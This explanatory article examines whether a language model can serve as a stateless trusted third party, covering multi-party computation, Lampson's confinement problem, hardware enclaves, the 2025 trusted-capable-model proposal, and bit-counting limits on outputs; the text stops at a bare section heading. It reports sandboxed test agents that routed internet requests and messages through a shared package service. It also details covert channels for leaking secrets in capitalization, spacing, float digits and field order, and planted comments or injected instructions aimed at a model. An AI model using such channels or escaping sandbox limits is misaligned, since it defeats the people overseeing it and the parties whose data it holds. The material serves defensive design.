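# Information flow control and statelessness as design constraints for machine-learning intermediaries

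## The problem of a go-between that sees secrets

In the millionaires' problem, a puzzle in cryptography, two people want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed it in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) as the smallest case of a general problem, in which several people each hold a private number and want to compute some function of all the numbers without anyone learning more than the result implies. Secret ballots have this form, as does negotiating the price of a house, where the buyer and seller each have a bargaining strategy and want to learn only the outcome, either a price or no deal.

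No method can tell Alice the result and also hide what that result implies. If she has three million and learns that Bob is poorer, she knows that he has less than three million.

The oldest solution is an intermediary, meaning a party or program that receives private inputs from others and returns an agreed result. Both millionaires tell a lawyer their figures, and the lawyer names the richer one. In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) described the ideal intermediary as a deity on everybody's side, who computes the answer reliably and reveals nothing else. Human intermediaries fall short of this ideal and are expensive. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo traced most of the expense to staff and the controls that keep them honest. His example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities on the web. The leading one could charge several hundred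 dollars for a certificate, while the security software that used it cost a few dollars. A breach of privacy is also often irreversible.

Danish sugar beet farmers faced this problem in the 2000s, when the European Union cut its support for beet production and several thousand of them needed a way to trade their production contracts. An auction was the natural solution, but someone had to see the bids, which reveal a farmer's finances and productivity. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues write in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that farmers would have been reluctant to show their bids to Danisco, the only beet buyer, because it was also renegotiating their contracts. Excluding Danisco was a poor option too, because it administered the contracts and some of them secured debts that farmers owed it. A consultancy could have run the auction at a very high price, but the two sides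 would still have had to agree on who at the consultancy could see what and who would be responsible for a leak.

### Doing without the intermediary

The Danish organizers instead chose multi-party computation (MPC), a kind of cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result without showing anyone their inputs. Yao's protocol for the millionaires is an example. Suppose Alice has six million and Bob has four million, and both know that each fortune is between one and ten million.

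1. Bob picks a large random number x and encrypts it with Alice's public key, so that only Alice can decrypt it. He shifts the result by an amount that depends on his wealth and sends it to her.
2. Alice undoes the shift in all ten possible ways and decrypts all ten candidates. The fourth one is x, but all ten look equally random to her, so she cannot tell which one Bob started from.
3. She reduces the ten numbers to their remainders after division by a prime. She leaves the first six alone, because she has six million, adds one to each of the last four, and sends Bob the list along with the prime.
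4. Bob checks the fourth entry. It still matches x, so Alice has at least four million. Had she owned less, the entry would have been off by one. He tells her the conclusion.

Bob knows the correct value of only the fourth entry, so he cannot tell where Alice began adding. Alice sends remainders because, if she sent the full numbers, Bob could encrypt each one with her public key and find the ones she altered.

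The number of bits this protocol sends grows in proportion to the range of possible wealth. Yao's general result does better. If the function is written as a circuit of C elementary logic gates, the parties can compute it by exchanging on the order of C · log(1/εδ) bits, where ε is how far a party's estimate of the other's input may differ from what the result alone implies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Functions that need larger circuits therefore take more communication to compute privately.

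The sugar beet auction was simple in this sense. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project jointly acted as the auctioneer, and each bid reached their servers in shares. A share can be pictured as a point on a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. One point alone is compatible with every possible number, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its own shares without sending any messages. Comparing two numbers takes several rounds of messages, but the servers needed only about a dozen comparisons to find which of 4,000 possible prices matched supply with demand. On January 14, 2008, they processed the bids of 1,229 farmers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

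MPC still requires some trust. Any two of the three organizations could have pooled their shares and read every bid, and Bogetoft and colleagues assumed that all three would follow the protocol. The price comparison with the consultancy is also a little unfair, as they concede, since a research team did the work for free. No protocol can stop Alice from lying about her wealth, but as Yao noted, it can at best ensure that she cheats in no other way.

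The limit of MPC that matters most here, as Szabo pointed out, is that it carries out exactly the algorithm the parties specify. If they want an intermediary for its judgment, such as whether one party's business plan is too close to the other's or whether code mishandles customer data, there may be no algorithm to write down and therefore no circuit to evaluate.

### Lampson's confinement problem

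The alternative is to keep an intermediary that sees everything and restrict what it can pass on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) studied a version of this well before Yao. In it, a customer gives data to a service, which is a program that someone else wrote and owns. The service can do harm by computing the wrong thing or by passing the customer's data to its owner. Lampson thought the leak was more insidious because, unlike a wrong answer, it generally leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program, including a malicious one, so that it cannot leak data.

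The note lists ways in which data might escape. The service could store the data and return it when the service's owner next calls it. It could also write the data to a file or send it in a message to the owner's program. If the system refuses to open a file for reading while another program is writing to it, the service can signal by opening and closing a file for writing. The owner's program tries to read the same file, and each success or refusal conveys one bit. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while the owner's program measures changes in the machine's speed. That signal is noisy, but with the right encoding a message can still get through slowly, as long as the service has any effect on performance.

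Lampson then built up a set of rules, most of which repair the one before. The first is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would then be enough to confine it. But almost every useful program calls the operating system, even if only to read a disk, and the file trick works through just such innocent-looking calls. Lampson therefore replaced total isolation with a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer.

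The operating system has to fall on the trusted side, and it therefore has to close the remaining channels itself. (A channel is any path by which information leaves a run of the program.) Lampson sorted them into three kinds:

- Storage channels are files and other places that the operating system maintains, where the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce.
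- Covert channels are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

He considered storage channels manageable once the designers have found all of them. For the other two kinds, he proposed masking, which means that the customer, not the service, determines what goes into them. He also proposed enforcement, which requires the operating system to make the program's covert effects match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic.

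Lampson uses the bill as his example of a legitimate channel that leaks. The owner of the service must get a copy of it, and a malicious service can hide part of the customer's input in the last digits of the charge. A rigid format for bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Masking cuts it to zero by having the customer set the price. Lampson points out that purchase orders already work this way, although the arrangement sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its rates, the customer computes what is due, and the vendor may decline the job.

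He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he expected enforcement to take substantial resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of leaving a covert channel open and bounding its capacity, the number of bits it can carry. So by 1973 there was already a demand for memorylessness, and the idea of counting the bits that can't be stopped. Later researchers formalized information flow control mathematically, with lattices of security labels and a guarantee called noninterference.

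Lampson's service had a single customer, and whatever it returned to that customer was harmless because the data was the customer's own. An intermediary between two parties, such as the millionaires, returns its answer to people who must not see each other's inputs. The answer is then a legitimate channel, like the bill, and nobody can close it without making the intermediary useless.

### A language model in the role of the service

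Training sets a language model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Serving a request reads the weights but does not change them. The serving software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the sequence of tokens forms the context. For an intermediary, the context would hold the agreed instructions and every party's private input. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes new intermediate values, and then produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the context, and repeats the procedure until the output is complete.

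Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the intermediate results for those earlier tokens every time, the software keeps some of these results, called keys and values, in memory. This store, the KV cache, is effectively a working copy of the private inputs in another form.

A run is one complete use of the model, from receiving the inputs to releasing the output. State is anything that a computation leaves behind where a later one can read it. A run needs state internally, since the KV cache has to survive from one token to the next, but Lampson's rule concerns what survives from one run to the next. He observed that an ALGOL procedure is memoryless if it has no persistent variables of its own and touches no global ones. The bare model passes that test because it computes probabilities from only fixed weights and a context. The software around it may not pass,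 because it may keep caches, logs and chat histories for ordinary reasons.

In principle, the parties could run the model itself under MPC and get its judgment without anyone seeing the inputs. Cryptographers have built many such systems, but they are slow. A model normally spends most of its computing time on the large matrix multiplications in each layer, whereas under cryptography the slowest steps are the small nonlinear ones in between, which require either many rounds of messages between the parties or very heavy computation on encrypted data. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for PUMA, the first such system to run a model with seven billion weights.

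*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems. It finds that the largest conventional demonstration had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while public models had passed a trillion. For a model of 70 billion weights, it projects between roughly two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method, compared with tens of milliseconds on ordinary hardware. At two minutes per token, an answer of 400 tokens (perhaps 300 words) would take about thirteen hours. The two-minute figure also leaves out some 1.4 terabytes of key material that the parties must receive beforehand. The projections extrapolate from experiments run under very different assumptions, and only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems has published results that can be compared directly. But the projected times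 are three to five orders of magnitude longer than those on ordinary hardware, a difference too large for any plausible error in the projections to explain.

### Isolation and proof in hardware

If the model must see its inputs unencrypted, the owner of the machine it runs on could read them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, describes the aim as protecting data "in use", while a program computes on it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says the technology should guarantee that outsiders can neither read nor alter the data, and cannot alter the code. Users then no longer have to trust the cloud provider's operating system, but they still have to trust the processor and its manufacturer.

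Isolation is of little use to a remote party who cannot tell what is running inside. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which code or model is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles. The attester is the machine, which produces evidence about itself, typically signed measurements of its software. A verifier checks that evidence against reference values and a policy. A relying party, such as a hospital about to send patient records, uses the result to decide whether to proceed. The paper separates trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice another party makes about it. Attestation can inform that choice but does not improve the code, so a party who learns exactly which program is running still has to know whether that program leaks data.

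Bogetoft and colleagues considered using a secure hardware box for the beet auction but were not convinced by it. Even if nobody could break into the box, one component would still hold every bid unencrypted. Somebody would also have to install, update and back up the box, so the parties would again have to argue about procedures, which MPC had let them avoid. Attestation solves part of this problem because it lets each party check the installed software for itself.

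A TEE protects the program inside it from the machine's owner, but it does not solve Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to protect customers from the program itself. Even on sound hardware, a model could carry one party's secret into the next run or work it into the wording of an answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model act as the trusted third party. The paper therefore also requires that the model be stateless and that information flow be explicitly controlled.

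## The 2025 proposal to use a model as a trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published their proposal in January 2025 and called it a trusted capable model environment (TCME). It addresses the same problem as MPC. Parties P1 to Pn hold private inputs x1 to xn and want to know y = F(x1, ..., xn) for an agreed function F. The answer should be correct, and no party should learn anything about another party's input. The privacy goal is best read in Yao's sense, that nobody should learn more than y implies.

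In MPC, the parties compute y by exchanging messages with each other. In a TCME, each party sends its input to an environment that contains a model M. The model computes F, and the environment returns y. The parties decide for themselves how accurate and efficient M must be. The environment must prevent everyone, including whoever runs the machine, from accessing the model's intermediate values.

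Before they send anything, the parties have to agree on more than F:

- the model
- the prompt, which describes the task in ordinary language
- limits on the inputs, such as their type and format
- limits on the outputs, ideally a short list of permitted answers
- a policy on how information may flow into and out of the environment

For the millionaires' problem, the parties might choose Gemma, one of Google's open models, and a prompt to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. A and B must be 32-bit integers, and the model may output only those two words. The paper acknowledges that this problem doesn't require a language model, but the same template works for questions that have no formula. The paper also allows for looser arrangements in which the intermediary has some authority to decide which queries to run. It advises caution here, since this would give the intermediary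 discretion that the parties can't fully specify in advance.

### The required properties

A TCME must be stateless, so the model cannot learn from the data it handles or retain any of it. After a run, the model holds no data that could leak, and the parties know that only the current inputs shaped the answer. Because the model has no record of earlier runs, it also cannot treat Alice worse because of something she asked last week.

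The TCME also needs explicit information flow control, meaning system-enforced rules on which data may influence which outputs and who may receive them. The parties fix these rules in advance, and they need a way to verify, without relying on the host's word, that the run used the right model, prompt and limits.

Finally, the model must be able to do the task and behave as the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted it for known backdoors and that monitoring tools can stop it if they detect an attack.

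The 2025 proposal illustrates these constraints with a thought experiment in which engineers build an open model directly into hardware. The parties X-ray the device and compare the image with the blueprints to check that it is the right model. Its memory is volatile and has a hardware erasure procedure, and the parties can switch the power off and on between runs. The device sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and it can output only a number from 1 to 10. It has no data except what the parties supply, so it cannot look up who they are and discriminate against them, although a business plan might well reveal who wrote it.

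Almost everything in this setup protects privacy or integrity. If the device rates a terrible business plan 9, neither the X-ray nor the power switch will expose the mistake. The parties have to establish separately, by testing or by theory, that the model rates business plans well enough.

In early 2025 the authors thought all of these properties were only partly achievable. They expected the first TCMEs to run inside TEEs, despite the hardware's limits at the time. They also argued that a TCME needs less trust than a general-purpose TEE, because a TEE must be safe for arbitrary code, while a TCME runs one known model with a fixed prompt and fixed limits.

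### An audit that can only answer YES or NO

One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a business keeps its promises about customer data, for instance that it never stores passwords unencrypted. The business does not want its secrets to leak in the process. The audit would go as follows:

1. The regulator and the business agree on a model and a prompt. The prompt tells the model to output YES only if the business stores private user data "in a way that would endanger the customer" after a breach.
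2. They hardcode both into the system, along with a template that permits only YES and NO.
3. The model gets access to the code and the database, but it cannot change anything in them.
4. If the answer is YES, the system notifies both sides.

Nobody could write this prompt directly as a circuit, but the example leaves several problems open. The business might submit code other than the code it runs, just as Alice might lie about her wealth. It also writes the text that the model reads, so it could plant comments meant to persuade the model that there is no violation, which would not work on a circuit. A bare YES includes no file name or line number, so the regulator cannot tell a false alarm from a violation without the kind of inspection that the business wanted to avoid. The wording is also loose, since a model that always answered NO would satisfy "YES only if".

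Shumailov and colleagues give three other uses:

- Research groups want to know whether they are working on the same question, which matters to students who need publications to graduate. Each group submits its projects as text along with an encrypted knowledge base, which the system decrypts only inside the environment. Models confer and return a single yes or no, or stop if they cannot agree. A separate TEE checks that the output obeys the limits.
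- A landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property, without watching the tenant all day. The model reviews the camera recordings at the end of each day, and it alerts both sides only if the damage is severe.
- A user wants attestation for a system whose code is partly proprietary. A public model reads the secret part and checks it against the user's concerns. The authors call the result a soft guarantee.

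The case for using a model is strongest for the research groups. Their inputs are free text at different levels of abstraction, deciding whether two projects compete requires judgment, and a wrong answer does little harm compared with one in an audit.

### Comparison with cryptography

The alternatives that Shumailov and colleagues consider are MPC and zero-knowledge proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces others that a statement about its secret is true without revealing the secret. The comparison comes out roughly like this:

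| | TCME | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Loosely defined questions about private data | A precisely defined function of several private inputs | Convincing others of a precise statement about a secret |
| What the parties rely on | An able, trustworthy model in a secure environment | Mathematical assumptions, parties that do not collude, or both | Mathematical assumptions behind the proof system |
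| Communication | One round, growing in proportion to the input | Can grow more slowly than the input, in a fixed number of rounds | Can be constant, with no interaction |
| Computation | One run of the model | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit |

Cryptography is the better choice for small, exact problems. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes a small circuit, while even a modest language model performs billions of multiplications. Cryptography's advantage shrinks as the question becomes more complicated, because the circuit grows while the computation needed to run the model changes much less.

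The table slightly overstates the TCME's advantage, because the parties could also run the model under cryptography, even when the prompt is loosely worded. The paper's claim that such problems are infeasible with cryptography is therefore about the computing resources this would take.

### What cryptographic inference costs

PUMA, which takes five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, is the usual example of this overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), which describes a working system built on the TCME idea, still puts the overhead at hundreds of seconds per token. Newer results are faster, at least for small models.

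Progress in MPC has been gradual. *SecureRouter* (2026) reports that even BERT, a small language model from 2018, can take over 60 seconds to run under MPC, compared with less than one second without it. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) sped up the best earlier GPU system of its type by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50 on BERT and GPT-style models. The client splits its input between two servers, which must both follow the protocol and not collude, much as the three organizations in the Danish beet auction had to.

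Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes on the client's encrypted input without decrypting it. Only the client can decrypt the result. The encryption scheme in recent systems handles addition and multiplication directly, so engineers have to replace exponentials, square roots and divisions with polynomials or iterative approximations. The server can also perform only a limited number of successive multiplications before it has to run bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation that allows it to continue.

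Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Cachemir* that this method takes less than 100 seconds per generated token for Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. That is three times as fast as PUMA but still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

An intermediary that answers YES or NO generates only about one token, so most of its computing time goes to processing the inputs. That time has fallen quickly for encrypted inputs. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, on one H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for an input of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

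If the time grew in proportion to length, two 10,000-token business plans would take a little over an hour on the eight GPUs. The actual time would probably be longer, since part of the work grows with the square of the length. But companies negotiating a merger could wait a day for an answer, so "infeasible" is already too strong for short documents, small models and one-word answers.

These systems have one client, who holds the only decryption key. If Alice and Bob both encrypted their plans for Alice's key, she could read Bob's plan if she obtained the ciphertext. They would need to split the key between them, which adds another protocol. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server computes what it is supposed to. An eight-billion-weight model may also not be a good judge of business plans.

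Zero-knowledge proofs can guard against a cheating server by convincing everyone else that the agreed model produced the answer, though they do not hide the inputs from whoever runs the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the prover first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, so that it cannot swap the model later. The prover then writes the whole computation as equations between numbers in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime.

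Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check it without adding it up. The prover and verifier exchange a few short messages per round, and each doubling of the number of terms adds one round, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In every round the verifier asks an unpredictable question, and a cheating prover will almost certainly answer at least one wrong. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table fixed in advance.

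Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-weight model and about two seconds to verify it, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving has since become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. They reveal some intermediate values, which in a TCME would depend on both parties' secrets.

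Anthropic's FlashProve offers zero knowledge. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion weights at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, although by default each proof checks only one output token, which would be enough for a one-word answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as ordinary serving software takes to read the same input.

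Song's main objection is that such proofs cover an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version that companies serve. That matters to a customer of a commercial service, but the parties to a TCME could agree to use the integer version. They would lose some accuracy. Solberg's integer model picks the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard text.

Proving that the right model ran now takes perhaps 40 to 90 times as much computation as running it, while hiding the inputs from the machine still takes thousands of times as much. A TCME's strongest advantage over cryptography is therefore in confidentiality, but it requires users to trust the environment.

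### The graph-coloring test

Shumailov and colleagues also tried a model on graph 3-coloring, a classic problem for zero-knowledge proofs. A 3-coloring gives each node of a graph one of three colors so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. A 3-coloring is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

In the textbook proof, the prover shuffles the three colors and seals each node's color in a digital envelope. The verifier picks an edge, and the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colors and learns nothing else. A prover without a valid coloring has some chance of being caught in each round, so after enough rounds, each with a fresh shuffle, a cheating prover is very likely to be caught. In a TCME, the prover would show the coloring to the model, and the model would answer YES or NO.

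The experiment used 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes, where each pair of nodes had a 10% chance of an edge. Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked whether a given coloring was valid and told not to produce code. These cases are easy because even the largest graphs have about 30 edges on average, so checking a coloring takes about 30 comparisons.

The model was right only 35% of the time. Of the colorings it approved, 83% were valid (its precision), but it approved only 14% of the valid colorings (its recall).

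The precision, which the paper presents as somewhat reassuring, is less impressive than it looks, because the three figures together imply that about 73% of the colorings were valid. A program that approved every coloring would have had 73% precision, and its accuracy, also 73%, would have been more than twice the model's. As a verifier, the model would have rejected 86% of honest provers and accepted about 8% of invalid colorings.

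The prompt may be partly to blame. It described the colors as numbers from 1 to 3, but its example used 0, 1 and 2. A model that followed the description strictly would have rejected any coloring that contained a 0.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that its score is now only of historical interest. The authors also observed that models of the time succeeded more often when they wrote a program to check the coloring, although the paper gives no figure for this. That observation remains more relevant because a program of a few lines gives the same answer every time, and the parties can read it before they rely on it. The authors suggest that a TCME could run such code in a separate enclave, or turn a request into a circuit that the parties evaluate with cryptography. The model would interpret the request, and ordinary software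 would do the exact computation.

### Does it only replace one trusted party with another?

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), liked the idea, though he called it "mostly science fiction today". His examples of suitable questions include which of two novel manuscripts has more sex scenes and which of two business plans is the riskier investment. He noted that, unlike a human intermediary, a model can be tested by Alice and Bob in their own lab as often as they like and deleted afterwards.

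A commenter under his post objected that, to compare two incomes, Alice and Bob could agree on a programming language and a trivial program that reads both numbers, prints the result and forgets them. *Artificial Intelligences as Trusted Third Parties (AI as TTPs)* (2025), a blog post from the following month, generalized the objection. Its author could not see how a TCME differs from any other trusted program protected by existing techniques such as access control, encryption and TEEs.

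The commenter is right about the environment. Erasing memory and restricting outputs work the same way for a language model as for a payroll program, and Lampson asked for much the same in 1973. The model supplies F. The commenter's trivial program can handle incomes, but nobody knows how to write one that picks the riskier business plan.

This flexibility means that the parties can no longer find out what F is by reading the code, so they have to rely on tests like the ones Schneier recommends. But if Alice can test the model for fairness in her lab, she can also use it to search for a wording of her business plan that tilts the model's output in her favor. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that open models may not be the best choice for that reason. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that running a TCME in a TEE effectively requires an open model, since the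 parties cannot fully attest weights and code that they are not allowed to see. The public model that audits private code partly solves this, but the parties then have to trust the auditing model's output too.

In a footnote, the paper accepts that a TCME replaces one trusted third party with another, but argues that the trust is of a different and weaker kind. Instead of trusting a conventional intermediary to be honest and keep their secrets, the parties trust the TCME's design, flow controls and statelessness to limit what it can store or reveal.

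Erasing the model's memory protects privacy well. A lawyer who has heard both parties' figures can repeat them years later, and no test beforehand can rule that out. A model whose memory has been erased cannot repeat them, and the parties can check in advance how the system erases it. But neither erasure nor limiting the model to YES or NO ensures that its answer is correct. The model may still be biased toward one side, and the parties have to trust its judgment much as they would trust the lawyer's.

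The paper's practical advice also reintroduces some trust in whoever runs the model. It recommends a neutral host that all participants trust to act fairly, with agreements on data handling and conflict resolution, plus monitoring and audits. Attestation shifts only part of that trust, from the host to the chip's maker.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that a TCME's guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. A typical security proof for MPC shows that anyone who could learn more than the output implies could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be intractable. Nobody has such a proof for a TCME, and Shumailov and colleagues expect part of this gap to be permanent. Human language is often too imprecise to map a request onto a mathematical function, and without a definite F, nobody can prove an answer correct. Limits on the output are easier to reason about. If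 the environment actually blocks everything except YES and NO, the answer to one run carries at most one bit, however badly the model behaves and whatever F was supposed to be.

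## Limiting inputs and outputs, and counting the bits that still get out

A YES-or-NO limit holds a run to one bit only if something other than the model enforces it. An instruction in the prompt can't enforce it, because a model can produce any text and one of the parties may have written its input to make the model break the limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate program, the reference monitor, checks everything that crosses the boundary against a fixed policy, and nothing may bypass it.

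The last condition is hard to meet. In a 2026 incident that the paper analyzes, OpenAI had restricted network access for its test agents and put them in separate sandboxes, but they could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents got the service to send internet requests for them and exchanged messages through its storage.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

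The input check is an ordinary program that runs before the model. In the millionaires' problem, it accepts only a 32-bit integer. Shumailov and colleagues would let it sanitize inputs as well as validate them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting bad inputs instead of trying to repair them. Rejection also leaks nothing about Bob if the program checks Alice's input separately and reports the failure only to her.

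The prompt is a fixed text with a blank for each input, and the parties can fill in only the blanks. Markers around each blank can label the text between them as data, not instructions. These markers help, but the model still processes everything as one stream of tokens, and persistent attackers have repeatedly gotten models to follow instructions placed inside them.

One of two ways to enforce the output limit is constrained decoding, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses for AI agents. Before the software picks each token, it rules out every token that could not continue a permitted answer. The output is always a permitted answer, even when the model would otherwise have produced a refusal or a request for a missing page, so a forced NO can mean "I can't tell".

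The other way is to let the model write freely and release its text only if a checker accepts it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted outputs as a regular language and running the checker in its own TEE. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one left-to-right pass. Such a checker can be short enough for the parties to read, and they can calculate exactly how many strings it accepts.

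That number can be surprisingly large. If the checker ignores capitalization, the model has 12 possible outputs instead of two, because "yes" can be capitalized in eight ways and "no" in four. If the checker also accepts up to three trailing spaces, there are 48 possible outputs, and a model could leak more than five bits in what looks like a plain yes or no.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) catalogs many places to hide data in AI agents' messages, including invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets and the order of the fields in a structured record. Ten fields can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so their order alone can carry almost 22 bits. Metere's monitor therefore rewrites each message into a canonical form, with one standard spelling and order. When only a few answers are allowed, the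 checker can discard the model's text and send its own copy of the answer, such as YES or NO.

A crash in the checker must also block the output. Metere notes that messaging software often ignores errors in its add-on filters so that a faulty one can't hold up delivery, but this means a broken filter lets everything through. The monitor cancels the message if any stage that enforces a rule crashes.

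### At most log2 of the number of outputs

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considers a program that takes a secret H and produces a visible output L. If the program is deterministic, an observer can group all possible secrets by the output they produce. She learns from the output only which group the secret is in. For example, if a program reveals the last five bits of a 32-bit number, the 4.3 billion possible secrets fall into 32 groups.

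If there is only one group, the output never changes and nothing leaks. This is noninterference, the guarantee that changing a secret doesn't affect anything an observer can see. An intermediary can't provide this guarantee because its answer has to depend on the inputs.

Smith measures a leak by how much it helps someone guess the secret in one try. Before the run, the best strategy is to guess the likeliest secret, which succeeds with probability V(H). After the run, the average chance of success is

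V(H|L) is the sum, over all outputs ℓ, of the largest value of P(L = ℓ | H = h) · P(H = h) across all secrets h.

The first factor is at most 1 and the second is at most V(H), so each term in the sum is at most V(H). With N possible outputs, the sum is at most N · V(H). One run can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most N. The leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that multiplier, so it is at most log2 N. Smith proves that the leakage is exactly log2 N if the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely.

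The upper limit holds without either condition, so it also applies to a model that picks its tokens at random and to one that is trying to leak.

| Permitted output | Number of outputs | Most that one run can leak |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 2 | 1 bit |
| YES, NO or "error" | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A count from 0 to 5 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| A 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
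| 400 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000 to the power of 400 | about 6,600 bits |

The second row is easy to overlook. A system that "only answers YES or NO" usually has a third outcome, because the model may refuse or the run may fail. If the recipient can tell a refusal from a failed run, there are four outcomes, or two bits. The 2025 proposal already has three outcomes, because the research groups get a yes, a no, or a stop if the models cannot agree.

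The parties could return to a one-bit output by reporting every failure as NO, but each crash would then look like a clean result in the regulator's audit. Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message or stay silent. Response time and message length can also carry information unless the system holds both constant.

The limit is also an average over all possible secrets, so a particular victim may lose more than the limit. If Alice asks whether Bob's fortune is exactly 4,000,000 and the answer is YES, she learns all 32 bits in one run. This is consistent with the average because, if all fortunes are equally likely, the chance of a YES is only 1 in 4.3 billion.

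Smith measures how easily an attacker can guess the secret because Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information, can understate that risk. One of his examples is a program that reveals the whole secret if the secret is divisible by eight and almost nothing otherwise. By Shannon's measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden. But an attacker learns the entire secret one time in eight, and by Smith's measure all but about three bits leak.

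The limit is the most information the output could carry, and a well-behaved model may pass on much less. *GIF* (2026) tries to measure the actual flow by slightly changing the numerical representation of one part of the input and estimating how much information about those changes reaches the output. This could show which inputs an answer depended on. But the measurement applies only near the input tested and depends on how the model behaves there, so the limit based on the number of possible outputs is safer when someone may be manipulating the model.

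### Two companies compare their customers' ages

Shumailov and colleagues give an example of how much a careless limit can let through. Two companies want to know how far their customers overlap in age. Each company marks which of five age ranges, such as 18–24 and 25–34, it targets, so [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] stands for the first two. In the cryptographic version, a small circuit compares the two lists position by position and counts the matches.

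The true answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, so it can leak at most 2.58 bits. How much it leaks depends on what the first company submits. Suppose the second company is equally likely to have any of the 32 possible lists. If the first company targets all five ranges, the answer is the number of ranges the second company targets, and the chance of guessing the second company's list rises from 1 in 32 to 6 in 32. If the first company targets only two ranges, the answer can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the chance rises to 3 in 32.

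For the version with a model, however, the 2025 paper sets the output limit as "a float representing the overlap". A float is a number that can have a fractional part, and a common 32-bit float can hold the second company's entire list with 27 bits left over. The model could answer 2.01101, for instance, where 2 is the correct overlap and the digits after the point are the secret list. A sound model would not do this, but the limit is meant to guard against a faulty or manipulated one.

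A checker that sees only the output can't enforce the words "representing the overlap", because it can't tell what a number represents. If the checker saw both lists, it could count the matches itself, and the companies would not need the model. The remedy is to permit only the six strings "0" to "5".

The input limit in this example is also loose. The model receives a list of ages as integers, with no stated maximum length. A long list of integers can hold an instruction, since each number could stand for a letter, whereas five ones and zeros are too few to hold one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) caps the length of such lists to prevent this.

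### Steering the permitted answer

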